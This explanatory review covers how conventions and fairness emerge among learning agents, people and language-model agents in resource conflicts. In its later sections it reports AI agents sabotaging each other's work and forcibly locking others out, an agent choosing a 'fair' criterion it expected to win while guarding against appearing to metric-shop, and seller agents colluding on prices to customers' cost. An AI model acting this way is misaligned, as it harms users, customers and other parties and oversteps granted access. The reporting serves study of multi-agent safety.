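The calculations below with V = 4 and C = 6, the fishing example and the final example about insisting on a principle are worked illustrations.

### Sharing rewards

In the Hawk-Dove game, adding w times the other player's payoff reduces fighting, but an owner still takes everything until w reaches 1. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study transfers of actual rewards, in which two players sign a binding contract to keep a fraction s of what they earn and give the rest to each other. Each then maximises s times its own payoff plus (1 − s) times the other's, which is equivalent to setting w = (1 − s)/s.

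Willis and colleagues calculate the largest share of its own reward, s, that each player can keep if cooperating is to be a best reply whatever the other player does. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. Players can keep three-quarters of their rewards (w = 1/3). In their game of Chicken, which pays 4 for taking the resource, 3 for sharing, 1 for yielding and 0 for fighting, players can keep two-thirds (w = 1/2). In Hawk-Dove with V = 4 and C = 6, they could keep only half (w = 1), because taking the resource from a Dove doesn't reduce the total payoff.

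A contract that is too weak to change anyone's behaviour can still spread the cost of a convention. Suppose an owner and an intruder each keep three-quarters of their rewards and give the rest to each other. The owner still takes everything and the intruder still yields, but the owner ends up with 3 and the intruder with 1, instead of 4 and 0.

Getting both parties to sign the contract is difficult because a party that already benefits from a convention has a reason to refuse. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to yield can get a payoff of 4 without a contract but only 3 with one. The contract also requires enforcement and a currency that both parties value equally.

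Players in larger groups can sometimes transfer less of their rewards if they choose carefully who receives them. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. Players can keep three-fifths of their rewards if they share equally with everyone, or three-quarters if each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits them.

Even so, some coordination problems remain. Willis and colleagues describe a game in which the group does best if exactly two of three players cooperate. Equal sharing leaves three equilibria, one for each possible defector, so the players need a signal or an unequal contract to settle who defects.

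### Giving way to cars that have waited longer

In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) simulated cars that first learn a right of way from their own payoffs and then make exceptions for others. A car gets 5 for crossing while the other stops and −6 for a collision, and its penalty for stopping grows the longer it has waited. Cars also pass on what they have learned to newcomers travelling in the same direction.

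With equal traffic, north–south cars gained priority in 508 of 1,000 runs and east–west cars in the rest. When north–south traffic was 30% heavier, the east–west cars learned to stop. This keeps the average delay down but makes the smaller group wait. When the imbalance reversed, the cars switched to the opposite rule in about 6,000 time steps, compared with about 25,000 to learn the first one.

After the cars had settled on a rule, the researchers added a "guilt" term. If the other car's accumulated cost exceeds a car's own by more than 4, the car with the lower cost subtracts half the excess from the value it places on going first. After enough such encounters, it gives way even when it has priority. The cars must know each other's accumulated costs, which gives a selfish car a reason to exaggerate its own. A car without guilt would also save time by never giving up its priority, so cars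 will keep making this exception only if designers build guilt into them.

Guilt reduced the number of cars that waited six time steps, the longest delay, from 650 to 425. The number that waited at least four steps stayed at 3,515, so the benefit came from shortening the worst delays. The Gini coefficient for the most delayed 0.1% of cars rose from 0 to 0.11, because they had all waited six steps without guilt and some waited less with it.

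Average travel time was 19.98 steps, compared with 24.53 with traffic lights that respond to arriving cars. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guilt, because cars without guilt also learned to avoid collisions.

### Charging agents for the delays they cause

An agent's marginal cost to others is what they would get without it minus what they get with it. Subtracting w times this cost from the agent's reward creates the same incentives as adding w times the others' payoffs, because the agent's actions don't affect what the others would get without it.

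For example, a Dove alone with the resource would get 4. It loses 2 of that if the other player shares and all 4 if the other player takes everything. Taking instead of sharing therefore adds 2w to the charge, the same amount that taking would subtract from a reward that included the Dove's payoff. The charge can still make learning easier by removing the part of others' payoffs that the agent cannot affect.

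*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* tests such a charge on cars that choose a route each day. Each car's reward is the negative of its own travel time, minus β times a measure of the delay it causes others. To calculate that delay, the simulator reruns the day without that car. Covering every combination of routes for ten cars with two routes each would take 10,240 extra runs.

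β is not a fixed weight like w, because the formula caps each driver's delay at 1 (using the tanh function). If the reward counts time in seconds, delaying one driver by a second at β = 200 costs a car as much as 152 seconds of its own time. At β = 0.3, delaying one driver by 21 seconds costs it only as much as 0.3 seconds.

The first network has 22 drivers and two routes. One route is shorter but has to yield where the routes meet, while the other is slightly longer and has priority. Everyone does best if all take the shorter route, and the simulated human drivers learn to do so within 200 days. Ten of them then switch to automated cars, which start learning from scratch while the remaining humans keep to their route. These are the average travel times in seconds after training, with the charge covering delays to all drivers:

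| Learning algorithm | Automated cars, selfish | Human drivers, selfish cars | Automated cars, with charge | Human drivers, cars with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UCB (tries uncertain options)** | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| **MAPPO (centralised training)** | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |
| **Independent deep Q-learning** | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |

Results were similar when the automated cars counted only the delays they caused each other, and when traffic conditions varied at random.

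The researchers say that the charge preserves the system's equilibria. For each positive value of β they tested, up to 100, they checked all 1,024 combinations of routes and found the same single equilibrium, with everyone on the shorter route. The training runs in the table used a β of 200. Their proof assumes that whenever changing route saves a driver time, it doesn't slow the others down overall. Under that assumption, giving more weight to others' delays can't reverse the driver's choice.

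Conflicts over a resource violate this assumption because what one party gains the other loses, so a weight above 1 would reverse a Hawk's choice to take everything from a Dove. The toy network therefore shows that a charge can help learners find an outcome that already suits everyone, but not that the charge would leave a cost-imposing convention unchanged.

A second test used the road network of Saint-Arnoult, which has 1,289 nodes and 111 drivers with three routes each. The selfish equilibrium there differs from the best outcome for drivers as a whole. Ten cars trained for 300 days with β = 0.3. Penalizing them for delays to all drivers reduced total travel time from 27,493.92 to 27,488.84 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds per driver. Six of the ten cars had shorter trips, but one car accounted for nearly all of the ten cars' combined 7-second gain.

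When the automated cars counted only delays to each other, they saved about 4 seconds in total, while the other drivers lost nearly 5. We would expect this if learners count only the costs to their own group. But total travel time with selfish cars varied by about 16 seconds, so none of these differences in total travel time is strong evidence.

### How much can selfish driving cost?

The "price of anarchy" is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues, 2022) derives upper limits on this ratio for cars with two kinds of cost. Personal costs, such as time and fuel, depend only on a car's own path. Proximity costs come from driving close to others. The model treats each patch of road at each moment as a resource that becomes more costly as more cars use it.

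Suppose that proximity costs rise linearly with the number of cars, and that each car's personal cost is at least a times its proximity cost in every equilibrium and every optimal outcome. The limit then simplifies to

(5 + 3a)/(2 + 3a)

This is 2.5 at a = 0 and 1.6 at a = 1. It approaches 1 as a grows, so selfish driving wastes little if cars hardly affect each other.

Zanardi and colleagues also trained two to four cars to cross an intersection or merge, both selfishly and under central control. The total cost of the worst selfish result was 1.16 to 1.41 times that of the best result, so even perfect rewards would reduce it by only 14% to 29%. Different training runs produced different "driving cultures", in which the cars crossed in different orders.

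The measured ratios probably understate the true ones, because each scenario had only five to ten successful training runs, which may have missed both the worst equilibrium and the best outcome. The theoretical limits assume that cars choose their whole path in advance, but the trained cars react to each other.

A low price of anarchy doesn't guarantee that learners will do well. In the two-route network, it was 1 because the only equilibrium was also the best outcome. Yet average travel time across all drivers was 22% longer with selfish Q-learning cars than with cars that paid the charge. The price of anarchy also doesn't measure how costs are distributed, since the Bourgeois convention is as efficient as equal sharing.

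### Sanctions from other agents

Punishment can create a new equilibrium. If anyone who takes the whole resource from a Dove loses more than 2 to punishment, sharing becomes the best reply to a Dove. If agents instead punish whoever breaks the prevailing rule, they can help a population settle on Bourgeois or anti-Bourgeois, which are already equilibria without punishment.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents observe every punishment in the group but not each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict which behaviour the group would punish. It gets a bonus for punishing that behaviour and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else. Agents comply out of self-interest, to avoid punishment, but the bonus gives them a motive to punish that a purely self-interested reward lacks.

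Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in a three-colour version of the berry field described earlier, where half the agents preferred red, half preferred green and none preferred blue. On average over 20 runs, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field. Total rewards were higher than for agents without the bonus, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Rewards were also higher in ten runs of a game where agents had to concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution for apples to grow.

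The agents punished each other about as often as before in the berry field and more often in the cleaning game. The gains therefore came from a change in whom they punished. Some runs still settled on blue berries because chance patterns in early planting and punishment reinforced themselves. Public sanctions made agents respond to the group's disapproval, which need not match the costs those agents impose on others.

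The researchers also stopped updating the agents' predictions partway through training, because rewards in the cleaning game otherwise rose early and then fell.

### Taking turns with a shared signal

In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) left rewards unchanged and gave agents a shared signal to coordinate on. They simulated up to 64 independent learners fishing from a common stock. Each learner knew only the signal and its own past actions and rewards. The signal was a repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, but a date or the time of day could serve the same purpose.

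In the model, the catch is proportional to both fishing effort and the size of the stock. Suppose 60 boats share a stock that would level off at 40 if nobody fished, with a growth rate of 1. If all the boats fish at full effort, they catch three-quarters of the fish each round, and the stock shrinks by about a third or more per round until it is gone. If the boats take turns, with half staying in port each round, the stock settles at about 34 and supports a catch of about 13 per round.

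The boats could do equally well if they all fished at half effort. But learners that act independently, without seeing the stock or each other, can't rule out everyone fishing hard at once. The signal lets them learn different actions for different numbers, so they can take turns or let the stock recover.

Danassis and colleagues report that the signal raised total welfare by 258% on average and widened the range of conditions in which fishing was sustainable by 46%. They also report high fairness, and contrast this with territories, which can increase inequality.

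Like the traffic light described earlier, the signal can add correlated equilibria, but the old equilibria remain because agents can still ignore it. An agent still earns more in the current round by fishing out of turn. Since the signal doesn't make agents count each other's losses, they will take turns only if they value future catches enough.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

The main objection to relying on concern for others is that agents who all care about joint welfare may still want different outcomes. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two agents choosing between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, both get 0.

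An agent that wants the highest total payoff prefers Bach, which gives 5 instead of 4. One that wants the worse-off party to get as much as possible prefers Stravinsky. One that maximises the product of the two payoffs prefers to toss a fair coin, which gives 3 and 1.5 on average. If one agent maximises the total and the other maximises the worse-off party's payoff, they choose differently and both get 0.

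A coin toss settles the symmetric version, in which the payoffs are 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky. It gives both agents 2.5 on average and is the right choice under every impartial principle. The difficulty arises when the agents' positions differ, as they often do when one side of a convention bears the loss.

Separate training makes such disagreements more likely, because two companies may build different principles into their agents. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, learning methods designed to promote cooperation failed in games of this kind. One method has an agent punish any departure from its own idea of cooperation. An agent that aims for the highest total may therefore punish a partner for trying to make their shares more equal.

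Stastny and colleagues propose "norm-adaptive" agents, which accept several principles and look for one that their partner also accepts. These agents cooperated significantly more. Letting agents transfer rewards is another possible solution. If the two agents could split the reward of 5 from choosing Bach equally, doing so would be the best choice under all three principles.

But the parties might also disagree about how to split the rewards. Willis and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player's payoffs are three times the other's. One contract would equalise their rewards, while another would preserve the three-to-one ratio, and each player could claim that the contract favouring it is the fair one.

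Public sanctions could also help agents learn which principle a community already follows. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could use records of sanctions to adapt to the customs of different cities. Such records would not help two agents that meet without a common history.

Norm-adaptive agents can cooperate with more partners, but this also leaves them open to exploitation. Suppose an agent that accepts either concert gives way to one that insists on its favourite, and two flexible agents toss a coin. The first agent then gets 4 if it alone insists on Bach, 3 if neither agent insists, 2 if only the other insists on Stravinsky, and 0 if both insist. The second agent gets 2 if it alone insists, 1.5 if neither does, 1 if only the first does, and 0 if both do. Both agents rank the outcomes as they would in the Hawk-Dove game, so choosing a fair principle can become a conflict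 in which one side has to yield.

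## Do people and language-model agents settle resource conflicts in similar ways?

People who repeatedly face the same conflict often take turns yielding, but if one of them loses less by yielding, that person usually ends up doing it. Andreas Diekmann and Wojtek Przepiorka showed this in 2016 with the "volunteer's dilemma", in which one person has to make a sacrifice for the whole group to benefit. For example, when a crying baby wakes both parents, each would rather get up than leave the baby crying, but would prefer the other to do it. Volunteering is therefore much like yielding in the Hawk-Dove game.

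Diekmann and Przepiorka's participants played in fixed groups of three for 48 to 56 rounds and saw everyone's choices and payoffs after each round. When all three had the same costs, a volunteer got 30 and the others 80 each, and groups came to take turns volunteering. In groups where one "strong" member had a lower cost, that member volunteered most of the time. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* (2022) reports that several later experiments replicated these results.

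Suppose the strong member gets 70 for volunteering. If that member always volunteers, the other two get 80 each. If the three took turns, the strong member would average 76.7 and the others 63.3. Compared with taking turns, the convention that the strong member always volunteers raises the group's total from 203 to 230 per round but leaves the strong member with less. Refusing doesn't help the strong member as long as the others never volunteer, because then nobody benefits.

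People also rely more on conventions when more is at stake. Robert Hawkins and Robert Goldstone had pairs play the Battle of the Exes for 50 or 60 rounds. The smaller reward was 1 and the larger was either 2 or 4, so a pair missed out on 3 or 5 points when a round failed. According to *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions*, pairs who could change course during a round settled into more stable strategies when the larger reward was 4. When it was 2, they more often coordinated during each round instead.

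### How well do simple learners fit people's choices?

*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* compared three types of Q-learner with Diekmann and Przepiorka's data. One type decided whether to volunteer based on its own actions in the previous two rounds, while the other two chose whole sequences of actions in advance. The models could account for how people tacitly agree on who volunteers, and they fitted best when the learners gave little weight to future rewards.

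A learner that chooses a whole sequence needs to look ahead less, because the sequence can already include its turn to volunteer, so this need not conflict with the earlier result that taking turns requires patience. Coordination also improved when the learners considered the payoffs when designing sequences and favoured sharing costs equally. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people learn to take turns from self-interested rewards alone.

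Learning speed is another difficulty. In a 1995 model by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, learners needed more than 10,000 interactions before their behaviour stabilised. Q-learners in later work needed about a hundredth as many, which is much closer to the 50 or so rounds that people had.

The simulated robots in *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* matched people's efficiency and fairness in the Battle of the Exes. However, they had built-in reflexes that steered them towards rewards and away from each other. These reflexes improved both measures, so learning doesn't explain all of the robots' success.

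### People and artificial agents at a crossing

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, studied a conflict lasting about six seconds in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths cross. Both start with 50 points and lose about 17 for every second they spend speeding up or slowing down, until those points are gone. The first to cross gets another 50. If they collide, the vehicle's final score is −100 and the pedestrian's is −150.

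The 96 participants played 3,456 games against each other and averaged about 41 points. A pair that settled who went first while barely changing speed would have averaged almost 75 points per player. The player with a head start in position or speed went first more often. When neither had a head start, the vehicle tended to go first, so the pedestrian, who had more to lose from a collision, usually bore the smaller loss of going second. Participants didn't know whom they were facing, so they couldn't take turns with a particular partner, but each of them played both roles.

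Yang and colleagues then tested five small, fast language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Each model controlled one player for two seconds at a time, while the other player repeated a person's recorded movements. Given only a description of the game, three models increased the estimated risk of a collision without becoming more likely to go first. A fourth increased both the estimated risk and its chance of going first, and the fifth reduced both.

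The researchers compared successful and unsuccessful games between people and drew three principles. The players should make the outcome predictable early, one should claim priority while the other yields, and the one with the advantage should go first. Adding these principles to the instructions reduced collision risk for most of the models without making them less likely to go first.

Language models respond too slowly to play this game live. For a test with 24 new participants, Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy one model's choices under different instructions. The reported averages and percentages imply roughly these scores:

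| Instructions to the original model | Agent | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Description of the game only** | 21 | 10 | 30 |
| **Infer the other player's intentions first** | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| **Put avoiding collisions first** | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| **Follow the three principles** | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| **No agent (two people)** | 41 | 41 | 83 |

The agent that followed the three principles did better than people do against each other, but its human partners gained even more. This suggests that the agent went second more often or lost more by changing speed. When the model was asked to infer the other player's intentions, the agent did almost as well, but its partner got less than half as much.

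### Agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a longer conflict between copies of Claude, the company's language model. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language. Only one version could replace the original, and at first no agent knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

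Agents running every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Anthropic distinguishes four outcomes:

- **Force:** one agent shuts the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent give up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict.
- **No settlement:** the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

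Mythos 5 is the newest model Anthropic names in this experiment, and 98% of its episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly reached a settlement within two hours.

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some episodes an agent shut the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

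In many truces, the agents apologised, removed the harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a person to decide. Hawk-Dove players cannot refer the decision to anyone else. In Hawk-Dove terms, force and passivity both leave one agent with the resource, while referring the decision leaves open who gets it.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents decided for themselves which language to keep by holding a tournament based on how well the program performed in each. In one, the agent assigned to use Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win, then proposed an "objective, verifiable criterion". It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their tasks.

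Like a role cue, a performance test can avoid a fight by determining who yields. But the Rust agent proposed the test when it already expected to benefit, whereas a driver can't usually choose the right-of-way rule after seeing who arrived first. The test may still have been a reasonable way to choose a language, since speed is an advantage in a program. Two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, as *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out, and they had no part in the agreement.

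The same commentary notes that the researchers deliberately assigned incompatible tasks and gave the agents extensive control over the machines. The results therefore don't indicate how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. Every agent was a Claude model, and Anthropic did not publish the code or a formal paper. Each episode was a separate conflict, so the experiment shows how agents negotiate a settlement but not whether they would turn it into a convention.

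### When many agents need a common rule

Groups of language-model agents can form conventions when all of them benefit from making the same choice. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) arranged 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each had three neighbours. In each round, two neighbours each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see their last two, five or ten interactions.

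Whether all the agents agreed on one letter depended on how their network was connected. Across 432 simulations of 1,600 rounds each, groups made up of tight clusters kept more competing letters than groups where everyone was only a few links apart. Longer memory made the clustered groups settle faster into this divided state, but it slowed down the other groups. Agents that linked different clusters had less success, so the disagreement hurt them most.

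No agent had a reason to prefer one letter to another, so this game doesn't test who would yield in a conflict. Agents that compete for a resource have to act differently from each other, which can be hard for copies of the same model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

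Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when they paired each trained network with a copy of itself. Networks scored lower if their instructions left out the principle that the player with the advantage goes first. With that principle, the two copies could use their starting positions to take different roles.

Acting alike is less of a problem for agents that have the same goal, but it may harm others. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The sellers avoided a price war, and their customers paid more as a result.

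### What do these agents reveal about self-interested learning?

A language model has learned from human text before it enters a conflict, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. If it apologises or offers a truce, it may be repeating what people write in such situations or applying what its developers taught it. Telling a model to maximise its own score also differs from training it on a self-interested reward, because the model's parameters don't change during the game.

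Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found evidence of this difference in the letter game. They compared the agents' choices with two rules. Under a reward-based rule, an agent chooses the letter that has brought it the best rewards. Under "fictitious play", it chooses the best reply to what its partners have recently done. Suppose an agent remembers five interactions. In one, it and its partner both chose P, and it earned 100. In the other four, its partners chose M while it tried other letters. The agent would choose P under the reward-based rule, because P earned 100 the one time it was tried, but M under fictitious play, because four of its five partners chose M. The agents' behaviour fitted fictitious play better, so they seem to have been predicting their partners' choices rather than repeating the choices that had been rewarded.

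Yang and colleagues came closer to testing self-interested learning when they trained two more agents by reinforcement at the crossing. One learned from its own score, with small additional rewards for making progress and avoiding likely collisions. Its estimated collision probability stayed at about 15%. The other also received rewards based on the three principles, and its collision probability fell to about 5%. In a tournament among ten agents, the second agent had the highest average score and the highest joint score with its partners. Yang and colleagues conclude that task rewards alone are not enough to produce socially compatible behaviour.

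That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. The second agent earned more for itself than the first, so a self-interested agent would have had good reason to behave the same way. The first agent's problem was at least partly that it hadn't learned to serve its own interests well. The second agent's reward also gave very little weight to its partner's score. Over a game, an extra point for itself added about 0.02 to its reward, while an extra point for the partner added 0.0001, which corresponds to a weight w of about 0.005. The heavier penalty for likely collisions and the other added terms, which penalised unpredictable outcomes and mismatched behaviour, probably did more to improve its results.

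Both agents also started by imitating people and trained against partners whose behaviour was fixed. They could learn to fit in with existing habits, but their partners couldn't adapt to them, so the experiment doesn't test whether self-interested learners would develop a convention together.
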